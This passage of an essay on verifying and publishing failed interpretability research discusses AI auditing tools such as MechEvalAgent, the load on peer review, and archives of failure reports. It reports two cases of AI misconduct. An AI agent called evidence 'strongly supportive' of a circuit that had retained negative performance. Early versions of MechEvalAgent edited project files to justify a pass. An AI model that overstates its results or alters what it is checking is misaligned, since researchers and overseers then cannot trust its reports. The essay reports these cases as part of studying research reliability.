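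AI systems could take over much of this labour. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which runs a project's code, compares the results with the written claims and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, of which AI agents had produced 20 and people had produced 10. Three of the researchers checked the same projects with the same checklists:

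| Problems found by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both the human reviewers and MechEvalAgent | 67 |
| Human reviewers only | 20 |
| MechEvalAgent only | 51 |

Some of these problems were failures presented as successes. In one project, an AI agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, disabling the circuit did less damage than disabling random parts of the network. Someone who read only the conclusions would have counted both as positive results.

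The comparison somewhat favours MechEvalAgent, because it examined every project three times and a problem counted if it turned up in any run, whereas only one person examined each project. Some of the 51 problems also reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated code is a fault. Early versions of MechEvalAgent occasionally edited the project's files to justify a pass. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, so the finding that over 90% had some reproducibility problem can't be applied to published papers.

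But when Bai and colleagues prevented the system from running the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. Conference reviewers rarely have time to run code, so they presumably miss many of the problems that running it would reveal.

Other AI systems can redo experiments from scratch. *Mechanist* (2026) describes one that its developers tested on 16 recent interpretability papers. Human judges gave it 92% for carrying out experiments reliably and 83% for designing them, but these scores don't measure how many of the original findings held up. This kind of checking is also gaining recognition. The MLRC's Best Paper Award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers.

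Checks like these expose failures hidden in published projects, but not failures in work that nobody released. They also mostly affect researchers who share their code. Noël, who re-examined the work of two groups, argues that the groups' openness should count in their favour, because most groups release too little for anyone to check. If journals and employers disagree, some researchers may share less.

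### Too many papers, too few reviewers

Publishing more failures would add papers to a peer-review system that is already struggling. Language models have made papers easier to produce, and Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to almost 20,000 in 2026. Lee also cites an analysis by Pangram Labs that flagged 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews that year as entirely written by AI.

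One possible response is to limit how many papers each person may submit. Someone with one failure to report each year could still submit it, but a researcher with more papers ready than the limit allows would probably hold back the least impressive, which may well be the negative one. Overworked reviewers may also have little patience with replications, since the organisers of the BlackboxNLP challenge say that such work often lacks an outlet because its scope is narrow.

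Careful review would take a lot of time. In the MechEvalAgent study, people often took more than 3.35 hours to check a project written by humans. At that rate, one reviewer would need over eight working weeks to check 100 projects. MechEvalAgent took about an hour per project, so it could handle the routine checks and leave people to judge whether the experiment was a fair test. Reviewers have to read a registered report twice, first as a plan and then as a finished paper, so this format makes most sense for a few important comparisons. Forum posts and short database entries are better suited to the rest.

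### Searching archives of failures

Lee argues that a large archive of failures is now worth having because language models can search it. Before starting a project, a researcher could ask a model whether anyone had tried the idea and what went wrong. Lee adds that models trained mostly on successes may overestimate how often experiments work, and that a record of failures could correct this. Lee cites a 2025 study by Toniato and colleagues in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions.

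The argument holds for finding and reading reports, but language models can't search what nobody has written down. The chemistry result also may not carry over, because a failed reaction has a fairly standard description, whereas a failed autoencoder experiment depends on dozens of settings that the researcher may not have recorded.

The quality of failure reports is a bigger problem than their number. At the error rates used earlier (5% false positives and 20% false negatives), a careful team's report of failure divides the odds that a tool works by 4.75. A careless team might fail 90% of the time with a working tool and 95% of the time with a useless one. Its report divides the odds by only about 1.06, so it would take 29 such reports to match one from a careful team. A language model that weighted all reports equally could lead researchers to abandon a good method.

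Lee warns that many careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. Lee would label each failure as a flawed experiment, a sound experiment that found no effect, or a case where nobody can tell which it was. Sound experiments would nearly always deserve publication, but flawed ones only if other people are likely to repeat the mistake. This is sensible, although authors may not be the best judges of their own mistakes, and many failures in interpretability would be uncertain cases.

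A short standard form would help more than a label. It could list the model, task, baseline, settings tried, reason for stopping, and smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Jacopin recommends that every such study report that smallest effect. A researcher could fill in the form in about an hour, and a language model could use the entries to separate careful tests from abandoned ones.

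Lee proposes testing the argument by asking language models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, sometimes after showing them related successes, failures or both. In a similar test for interpretability, researchers could give a model the published papers on a tool, with or without the records of failed attempts, and ask it to predict the results of new comparisons before anyone runs them.
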